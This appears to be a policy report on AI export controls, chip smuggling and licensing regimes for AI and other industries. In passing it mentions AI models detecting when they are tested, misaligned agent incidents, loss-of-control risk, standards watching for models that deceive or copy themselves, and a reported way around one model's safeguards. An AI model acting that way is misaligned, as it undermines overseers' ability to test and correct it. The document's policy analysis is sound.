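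Three other changes came with it. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Chip factories have fewer ways to overcome the 2025 presumption when the chip's designer is in a restricted country. BIS formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, which had remained in the regulations unenforced for 18 months.

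Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department and others had pressed for action for months while Commerce obstructed it. As an "interim final" rule, it took effect without the usual prior public comment period. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes this route as often reserved for emergencies.

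Companies reacted within two weeks. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. The rule has already changed behaviour, at least among companies that could lose business or assets, but its effect on the computing power that Chinese developers can use will take longer to appear.

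### How many chips were smuggled

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips that reached China illegally, and the published estimates rest on quite different methods.

Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, used public reporting to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled in 2024. Their central estimate was 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Because the range is so wide, the estimate is best read as showing only that many chips were probably smuggled, in more than a few isolated cases.

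The research firm SemiAnalysis has a larger and more recent number. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measuring them by the electricity they draw. To turn this into a number of chips, divide by the power per chip. An H100 or H200 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts by itself, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that to 1.4:

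1,500,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 1.07 million chips

The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the power assumed per chip. It is 1.25 million at 1.2 kilowatts and 750,000 at 2 kilowatts, which is closer to the newer B200. The smaller count would be worse for the controls because, at the processing scores in the table above, 750,000 B200s deliver about 60% more computing power than 1.07 million H200s.

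SemiAnalysis bases part of its case on customs records. China lists imports by the country that made the goods, while Taiwan lists exports by the country it ships them to. So when a Taiwanese server reaches China through Malaysia, China records an import from Taiwan, and Taiwan records an export to Malaysia. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending. Some of the gap comes from ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But goods recorded as passing through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which is far more than an ordinary server costs and about the price of one with eight advanced AI chips.

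This is good evidence that AI servers took an indirect route, but weaker evidence for 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this indirect trade in the public statistics for 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight chips in each, that trade comes to about 220,000 chips. They would draw between 0.3 and 0.45 gigawatts depending on the model, a fifth to a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest has to come from earlier years, other routes and the firm's private sources, which outsiders cannot check. Customs records also don't show whether a server had a licence, so a lawful shipment of H200s could look much the same as a smuggled one.

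Court cases provide a firm but very low minimum for the number of chips smuggled. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 a chip, this is about 5,300 chips, or 4% of the central estimate for smuggling in 2024 alone. The cases alone can't show whether investigators catch a small fraction of the smuggling or the estimates are too high.

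Nvidia long played down the smuggling of its chips. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). This was his first such acknowledgement, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written testimony (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026), Huang maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, but conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone.

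Huang did not give a number, leaving unanswered what McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, calls the most important question of the hearings. McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, focuses on Megaspeed. The company ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, a tiny amount for a data centre builder, yet went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but it continued to receive chips from Nvidia's other customers. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Investigators have yet to establish what Megaspeed did with the chips or what Nvidia knew.

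### Who enforces the rules

In the Toshiba case, officials approved the exports because the seller lied to them. With AI chips, officials often saw no application, because a sale to a company in Singapore did not need a licence, and the seller was left to check the customer. McGuire considers the Megaspeed affair a warning about outsourcing enforcement to private companies. That concern is understandable, because the company checking the customer also earns money from the sale.

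BIS has little money or staff to do the checking itself. Its budget was about $191 million a year in 2024 and 2025, which had to cover all dual-use exports from the United States. For years, one export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. These officers visit buyers to confirm that goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. Even at the low end of the estimates, one person can't track thousands of chips across a dozen countries while also checking machine tools and aircraft parts.

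Under the November 2026 rule, this small agency must also process licences for five more countries and judge how much computing power foreign data centres supply, and to whom. The threat of penalties against countries that tolerate evasion may help by giving their governments a reason to look for smuggled chips themselves. Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer and developed software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect diversion.

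Several bills in Congress would go further:

- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a means of confirming their location, a technical question that belongs with the verification of international agreements.
- The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. The November rule has to reach cloud services indirectly, through the chips.
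- The AI OVERWATCH Act would write the ban on selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, into law for at least 18 months, so that a president could not lift it alone.
- The MATCH Act would tighten the equipment controls, among other things by banning the export to China of all ASML's DUV immersion machines, which shine light through a film of water to sharpen the pattern.

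In early December 2026, McGuire expected Congress to pass three export-control measures by year's end, including AI OVERWATCH and MATCH. He also pointed to a remaining gap in the rules, which do not prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

### What has happened to Chinese AI

The controls are meant to leave China with less computing power, and China certainly has less than the United States. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts US AI compute at about nine times China's, and *America and China* (Dan Wang, Freedom Frequency, November 2026) puts it at roughly seven times. Wu Hequan, a Chinese engineer, gives a much smaller gap, with 46% of world computing capacity in the United States and 21% in China (reported in Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Wu's figures cover all computing, including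 ordinary servers that no one restricts, so the higher ratios are the relevant ones here.

American technology companies earn more from AI and would have outspent Chinese ones even without export controls, so the controls did not cause the whole gap. Measuring their effect requires an estimate of how many chips Chinese companies would otherwise have bought, and there is no agreed estimate. Still, Chinese companies bought chips in large numbers before the controls, and some of them paid smugglers afterwards, which they would be unlikely to do if they could get what they wanted legally.

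Chinese developers have complained about the chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were his company's problem and that money never had been. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model, published in December 2025, acknowledges that the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories could devote huge amounts of compute to research, while his own team needed most of its supply just to serve customers. Companies have reasons to blame outside forces for falling short, but these statements are more credible because they also admit weakness to investors and customers.

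Meanwhile, Chinese chipmakers are selling far more. Companies shipped about two million AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm IDC cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Nvidia supplied 34% of them, or 678,000 chips, down 44% from a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up 86%. The trade paper DIGITIMES reported in July that domestic chips had passed half of the market, but Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, adds that Nvidia still dominated the training of frontier models.

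In June 2025, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. IDC's growth figures imply that Huawei shipped over 300,000 accelerators in the first half of 2025 alone. The two numbers may not cover the same products, and Huawei could draw on its stock of silicon from TSMC, so the comparison does not prove that Kessler was wrong about Chinese factories' output. But it does show that an official production estimate can be far from the number of chips customers receive.

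A count of chips also overstates Chinese industry's progress, because it gives a small chip for running finished models the same weight as a large one for training new ones. Quality is harder to track because companies keep secret their yields, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40% for Huawei's latest AI chips, up from about 20% a year before. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, has no EUV machines and has to expose the chips' layers several times with DUV. A low yield means that each working chip takes more wafers and more time on scarce machines. The equipment controls are very likely responsible for much of this disadvantage, because ASML would have been willing to sell SMIC EUV machines.

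Chinese AI models lag American ones by less than the gap in hardware would suggest. Wang estimates that American laboratories are six to nine months ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, had earlier found an average lag of seven months since 2023, so four years of controls have not visibly lengthened it.

A rough calculation shows how surprising this is. Researchers at Epoch estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A developer with one ninth of the compute would need about 3.2 halvings to catch up with a fixed target:

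log₂ 9 × 8 months ≈ 25 months

The actual lag is about a third of that. National compute totals are a crude proxy for what one laboratory puts into one model, since American companies also use a lot of compute to serve their many customers. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and from the outputs of American models, neither of which chip controls restrict. Rented and smuggled chips will have helped too. Restricting hardware has more clearly limited how widely China can use AI than how good its best models are.

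### Are the controls worth it?

Analysts at the Asia Society and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argue that the controls are working, and the compute ratio, SMIC's yields and the developers' complaints support this view. Their case is strongest for equipment, because few companies make it, the machines are hard to smuggle, and China has had no commercial substitute for EUV lithography.

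CSIS has published the opposing view that the controls speed up China's push for self-sufficiency in chips. In this view, each Chinese company that loses access to Nvidia becomes a customer for Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better chips. IDC's figures fit this account well. But some of Huawei's growth would have come anyway, because Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before 2022. It created a national chip investment fund in 2014 and set targets for domestic production in 2015.

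The reopening of H200 sales partly tests whether the controls were the main thing driving Chinese buyers to Huawei. If they were, relaxing them should have slowed the switch. Instead, Nvidia's shipments fell sharply in the half-year after BIS relaxed its policy, while Huawei's nearly doubled. One possible reason is that Beijing had been pressing companies since 2025 to buy Chinese chips. That suggests that China now pursues self-sufficiency regardless of US policy, and that selling it more chips won't restore the old dependence. A defender of the CSIS view could answer that the controls led Beijing to pursue self-sufficiency in the first place, and the figures can't rule that out.

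Chatham House, the British foreign affairs institute, has also objected that controls on hardware do not limit gains in efficiency. The usual example is DeepSeek, which reported spending about $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of V3, far less than observers thought such a model required. That sum excluded staff and earlier experiments, and the chips were H800s, which Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China until late 2023. DeepSeek's success therefore reflects a badly set export threshold as well as clever engineering. Efficient methods also spread, so a company with nine times the compute can use them too. They let a follower reach last year's level at lower cost, but do not by themselves close the gap with a leader that adopts them.

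A Brookings commentary argued that the controls were not worth the lost sales, partly because it assumed that AI progress was levelling off. A lead in compute would have been worth little if models had stopped improving, but they have kept improving since then. Nvidia did lose sales. When the government stopped H20 exports in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter for stock and orders it could no longer use. Huang also told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology.

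The cost still differs from that of the 1980s controls, which fell mainly on low- and medium-grade goods. For most of this period, TSMC could not make enough advanced AI chips to meet demand, so Nvidia could often sell a chip to another buyer if it did not sell it to China. Lost sales would matter much more if the supply of chips exceeded demand, or if Chinese suppliers used their protected home market to compete for customers abroad.

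### Whether slowing a rival makes AI safer

A control can succeed in slowing China without making anybody safer. The link depends on which danger one has in mind.

The November rule's own list of threats includes Chinese use of advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. Less compute plausibly means less harm from these threats, because a government that can run fewer copies of a model can attempt fewer operations at once. But an intelligence service needs only a small part of a country's compute and would be among the last users to go without. No public evidence shows that the controls have prevented a particular attack or weapons project.

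Slower Chinese development would also delay access to advanced AI for criminals and other small groups. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, and they reach these groups within months of an American model of similar ability. As with a delayed nuclear programme, the extra time is useful only if people use it, for example to fix software that the next open model will be able to attack.

The hardest case for export controls is the risk that a developer loses control of its own AI system. This risk may be greatest at whichever developer is ahead, and the leading developers are American. Holding back the second-placed country does not directly reduce the risk from the first, but it might help indirectly by giving the leader room to be careful. Parrack makes this argument, writing after a series of incidents with misaligned AI agents. On this view, the real American advantage is the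 ninefold lead in compute, which becomes more valuable as AI improves because it can then run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel. The United States could therefore slow its frontier development without falling behind.

A weakness in the argument, which Parrack discusses as an objection, is that the United States might slow down and the export controls might then fail. If the SemiAnalysis estimate is roughly right, the controls have already partly failed. China might also pool its compute in one project while American companies continued to divide theirs.

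A larger problem is that the export rules don't require American companies to use their lead to develop AI more cautiously. Officials have mostly defended the controls as a way to win a race, and a developer who expects to win may see even less reason to slow down. The controls may also make China less willing to accept joint limits on AI, since it would be agreeing to stay behind. The controls could instead give China a reason to bargain if the US government offered to relax them in return, but so far the government has traded access to chips mainly for a share of the revenue.

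## Licensing and approval before use

Unlike export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, licensing requires the developer to show that the technology is safe. In most industries, a company can sell a product until somebody proves that it is dangerous. Where the law requires a licence, the company can't sell the product until it convinces an official that the product meets a standard.

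### The steps of a licence

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By law, the drug must be safe and must work for its intended use. The company supplies the evidence, usually from trials that start with 20 to 100 people and end with 300 to 3,000. FDA scientists review the data and can inspect the factory. Approval comes with conditions, such as which patients may take the drug and what the label must warn about. After approval, the company must report side effects, and the FDA can withdraw its approval.

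The power to withdraw an approved drug matters because trials are too small to reveal all rare side effects. By the rule of three, a serious side effect that appears in none of 3,000 patients could still affect one patient in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases if a million people took the drug.

A licensing law also has to specify whether an applicant may go ahead if officials don't decide by a deadline, or must wait until they do.

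### Medicines

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. By common estimates, 10,000 or more children were born with missing or malformed limbs. Under a 1938 American law, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly judged the thalidomide application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time, until the applicant gave up in March 1962. By then the applicant had given American doctors about 2.5 million tablets as an experimental drug, and the FDA counted 17 affected children.

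The United States handled thalidomide better than West Germany, which had no comparable approval system. But Canada also reviewed drugs before sale, and its officials allowed thalidomide to be sold in 1961. Kelsey's persistence may have mattered as much as the law she applied.

Congress responded in 1962 with a stricter law that required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval. Requiring proof that a drug worked would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

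Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that new drugs fell from about 42 a year in 1951–62 to about 16 a year in 1963–70. He saw little sign that the drugs still being introduced were better on average, and estimated that the net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their medicines.

Some of that fall would have happened anyway. The number of new drugs had begun to drop before 1962, and it dropped in Britain too. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the two countries and found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. By that comparison, the 1962 law could explain roughly a halving of new drugs per research dollar. The law also had benefits that a count of new drugs doesn't measure. When the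 FDA reviewed 3,443 products approved between 1938 and 1962, it found 1,051 of them ineffective.

Later researchers have tried to weigh delay against harm directly. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which shortened its reviews. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2005) estimated that the faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000. This is strong evidence for paying for enough reviewers. It is of little use in deciding whether to require review at all, since the FDA still checked every drug.

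How much proof an agency should demand depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a drug works with probability *p*, does good worth *B* if it works, and does harm worth *H* if it doesn't. Approving it is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or *p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If the possible harm equals the possible benefit, a little over 50% confidence is enough for an agency to approve a product. If the harm is 99 times larger, the agency should require over 99%. These thresholds leave out the option of waiting for more data. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, applied a fuller version of this reasoning to clinical trials, which by convention allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. They calculated that the FDA should accept a 24–28% chance for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment.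 For prostate cancer the best figure was 1.2–1.5%, so the usual standard was too lax.

### Aircraft

An airliner's design, the factory that builds it, the airline and the pilots all need certificates. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement. Certification doesn't explain all of this improvement, because engines, radar and flight simulators also got better, and airlines have their own reason to avoid crashes, which lose them customers. Regulators also write the lessons of each accident into later certification rules, so the effect of certification is hard to separate from that of accident investigations.

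The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of letting an applicant check its own product. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let some Boeing employees certify parts of the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. The MAX had a new automatic system that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the plane was climbing too steeply. Late in the design, Boeing made the system about four times as powerful but still let it act on a single sensor. According to a 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee, key FAA officials did not know this. The committee also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of responding Boeing employees with delegated authority said they had perceived undue pressure.

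Faulty sensor readings set off the system on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The FAA could have grounded the plane after the first crash. That December it estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but it relied on a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX first, and the FAA followed two days later.

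Deception was a cause as well as delegation. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system, much as Toshiba Machine had deceived Japan's trade ministry. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

### Robotaxi permits in California

Driverless cars were among the first AI systems to need a licence. In California the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, charge for driverless rides at any hour in San Francisco, despite the city's objections.

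On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented what happened. The department said it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video.

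Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, including in Texas, where it had needed no comparable state permit. It recalled 950 cars to change their software, its chief executive resigned, and in 2024 it paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending over $10 billion.

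On the four-step yardstick, the suspension clearly changed behaviour. Its effect on harm is less certain, because robotaxis may prevent more crashes than they cause. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of the company's driverless travel with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. If that finding is right, keeping such cars off the road allows preventable harm, much as delaying a good drug does. But California withdrew the permits of one company it distrusted and left Waymo's in place, so the public could still use the technology.

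### China's filings for generative AI

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to complete a security assessment and a filing before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, they wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China to accept the filing before launching the service. The agency had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and about 600 by late 2025. The rule doesn't apply to research or to services not offered to the public in China.

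A 2024 technical standard requires companies to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The first group of risks concerns content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and infringement of personal rights. The standard also recommends that companies watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these.

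The evidence on delay is mostly anecdotal. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the whole process took months. Baidu showed its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone only at the end of August, though regulators were still writing the rules for most of that time.

China's system shows that a government can check hundreds of AI services before release without halting its industry. This was possible partly because the checks cover something easy to measure, such as how often a chatbot refuses questions about Tiananmen Square. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model would help a skilled attacker or escape its developer's control.

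### Staged approval in Utah, postponed assessment in Europe

Utah is trying a more gradual approach in a state-approved pilot that began in October 2026. Nolla Health's AI system can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of skin treatments (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

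By the rule of three, if physicians find no serious mistake in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and if they find none in 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. Those rates may be acceptable for acne cream but would not be for a drug with dangerous interactions, so the short list of treatments probably protects patients more than the early reviews do.

The European Union's AI Act relies on "conformity assessment", a procedure from product safety law. The assessment covers high-risk systems, including AI used to screen job applicants, mark exams or decide who gets credit, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts. The provider must manage risks, check its training data, keep records, allow for human oversight, and test accuracy and security. It then declares that the system conforms, puts a CE mark on it, and in many cases registers it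 in a public database. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

In most of the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, providers assess their own systems. Outside bodies check some biometric systems and many of the products that already needed an outside check. For a hiring tool, the process is closer to a signed statement backed by penalties than to an FDA review.

None of this has been tested in practice yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

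### Should frontier models need a licence?

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) made an influential case for oversight of frontier models. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release, that developers don't know how to reliably stop a released model from doing harm, and that a model's weights can't be recovered once they spread. The paper proposed safety standards, a duty to keep regulators informed, and ways to enforce both. The strongest enforcement option was to require a licence to deploy a model, and perhaps to develop one. Under the formula above, if the harm from the worst outcome is far larger than the benefit of releasing a model a few months earlier, officials should want to be very confident that the model is safe before they allow its release.

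Critics reply that nobody knows how to provide that confidence. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but if testers don't find one, they may simply not have tried the right prompt. Some models can also detect when researchers are testing them. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece from June 2026, cites the lack of tests as a reason to license private companies to develop them instead of funding a government laboratory.

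In 1962 many drug companies did not run rigorous trials, and they learned to because the law required "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Licensing can therefore create demand for better tests. But drug trials measure the outcome that matters, whether patients recover, while AI tests usually measure a proxy for the outcome of concern. Until AI tests improve, regulators could use licensing to block frontier models that are obviously dangerous, but not to certify that a model is safe.

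Critics also worry that large companies would use licensing to keep out small ones. This concern grew in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to create a licensing agency. Evidence from drug regulation partly supports the critics. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) found that FDA rules reduced research productivity much more at small firms than at large ones, which also gained from the weaker competition.

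The usual reply is to exempt small developers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, counts about five such companies. These thresholds protect start-ups, but regulators must then deal with a few powerful firms that know far more about the technology than they do, as the FAA did with Boeing.

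Licensing suits open-weight models least, because every licence described so far depends partly on being able to take a product off the market. Supporters of licensing can fairly argue that a check before release matters more when a model can't be withdrawn. But the check wouldn't cover models from countries that don't require one. An American licence could keep foreign companies out of the American market, as the FDA does with foreign drugs, but criminals could still download foreign models illegally. Chinese developers are about seven months behind, so licensing American models would delay many kinds of misuse by months at best.

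The case for licensing is stronger when the risk is that a developer loses control of its own model, because an American licence would cover most of the leading companies. But to address that risk, the licence would have to apply before a company uses a model internally, and most existing proposals apply mainly to public release.

### Who would do the checking

The obvious candidate in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models companies submit voluntarily. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year. The extra money the FAA said it would need to stop delegating is 120 times CAISI's budget. Sexton also concedes that a government agency might be slow, and that a president could use the agency's power over releases for political ends.

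The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an OpenAI proposal for compulsory CAISI testing before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the tests ran late, much as a drug maker could go ahead under the 1938 drug law if the regulator missed its deadline. Understaffing at CAISI would therefore not delay releases.

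Alternatively, the government could license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the idea, traces it to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The foundation expects auditors to compete on quality, since developers would avoid slow or incompetent ones and the Commerce Department could revoke the licences of those that did shoddy work.

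However, a developer may find it hard to tell a thorough auditor from a slow one, and has little reason to prefer the thorough one. Sexton warns that auditors paid by AI companies could become rubber stamps. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013), suggests that this danger is real but fixable. Pollution auditors whom factories chose and paid routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI law could copy this arrangement at little cost.

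### An unofficial licence in the United States

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary testing programme and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government introduced it anyway. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a general release on 8 July.

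The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, but its description fits the events. OpenAI delayed a product because officials asked, and it had just seen what could happen to a company they were unhappy with. But the arrangement lacked many parts of a proper licence. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Sexton points out that the government acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company reported a way around its safeguards, but took no action against OpenAI's similarly capable GPT-5.5. Without a published standard, companies don't know what they have to prove, and the public can't tell whether a decision was made for safety or political reasons.

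LawAI, a legal research organisation, had earlier surveyed the powers a president could use to oversee frontier models. It concluded that export controls and the Defense Production Act could provide some of this oversight, but a full licensing system would need a new law. It also noted that export rules generally don't cover published software, so this unofficial licence does little to restrict open-weight models after release.

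### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had several AI bills before it but had passed none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most detailed. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test | Power over release | Status |
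|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval needed before release | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Commerce Secretary could block a model | Discussion draft in the House, with sponsors from both parties |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Government could block a dangerous model, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised by its Democratic sponsor, without its original Republican co-leader |
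| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency | Review needed before release | Introduced in the House on 18 September |

Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing system, in which a company must wait for approval. The SAFE AI Act goes further in other ways: its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. That limit could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the bill as a minimum standard that states may add to. Most of its provisions would start 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem, but the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

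Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. But, as Sexton notes, nobody would have to approve a model before release. The fine would be up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A year-long violation would therefore cost at most $365 million, about a tenth of what a company at the bill's top threshold spends on AI development annually. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the narrower American AI Security Act would have the NSA check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

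Senate leaders have been negotiating separately. Their September draft would have let the government block certain unsafe models, subject to appeal in federal court, but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In a letter posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute objected to trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones and asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles, which included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

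Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. A bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Meanwhile, the administration is adding its own requirements. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

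### The British position

Britain has moved away from a binding AI law. In 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a bill, saying that voluntary testing agreements with the leading developers were working but needed legal force (Tech Monitor). The government's legislative programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). The programme relies instead on changes to sector-specific rules and on "sandboxes", in which companies try out AI products under supervision (law firm Lewis Silkin, 2026, *King's Speech 2026*).

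In September the government also declined to support a private member's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. It was still "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). For now, British officials can test a frontier model before release only if its developer agrees.

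## Bans and orders to stop

A ban makes an activity illegal for everyone, whatever evidence of safety a company could offer. Unlike licensing, it doesn't require officials to judge whether a particular product is safe enough. An order to stop applies only to one product or one company, as when California suspended Cruise's driverless-car permits.

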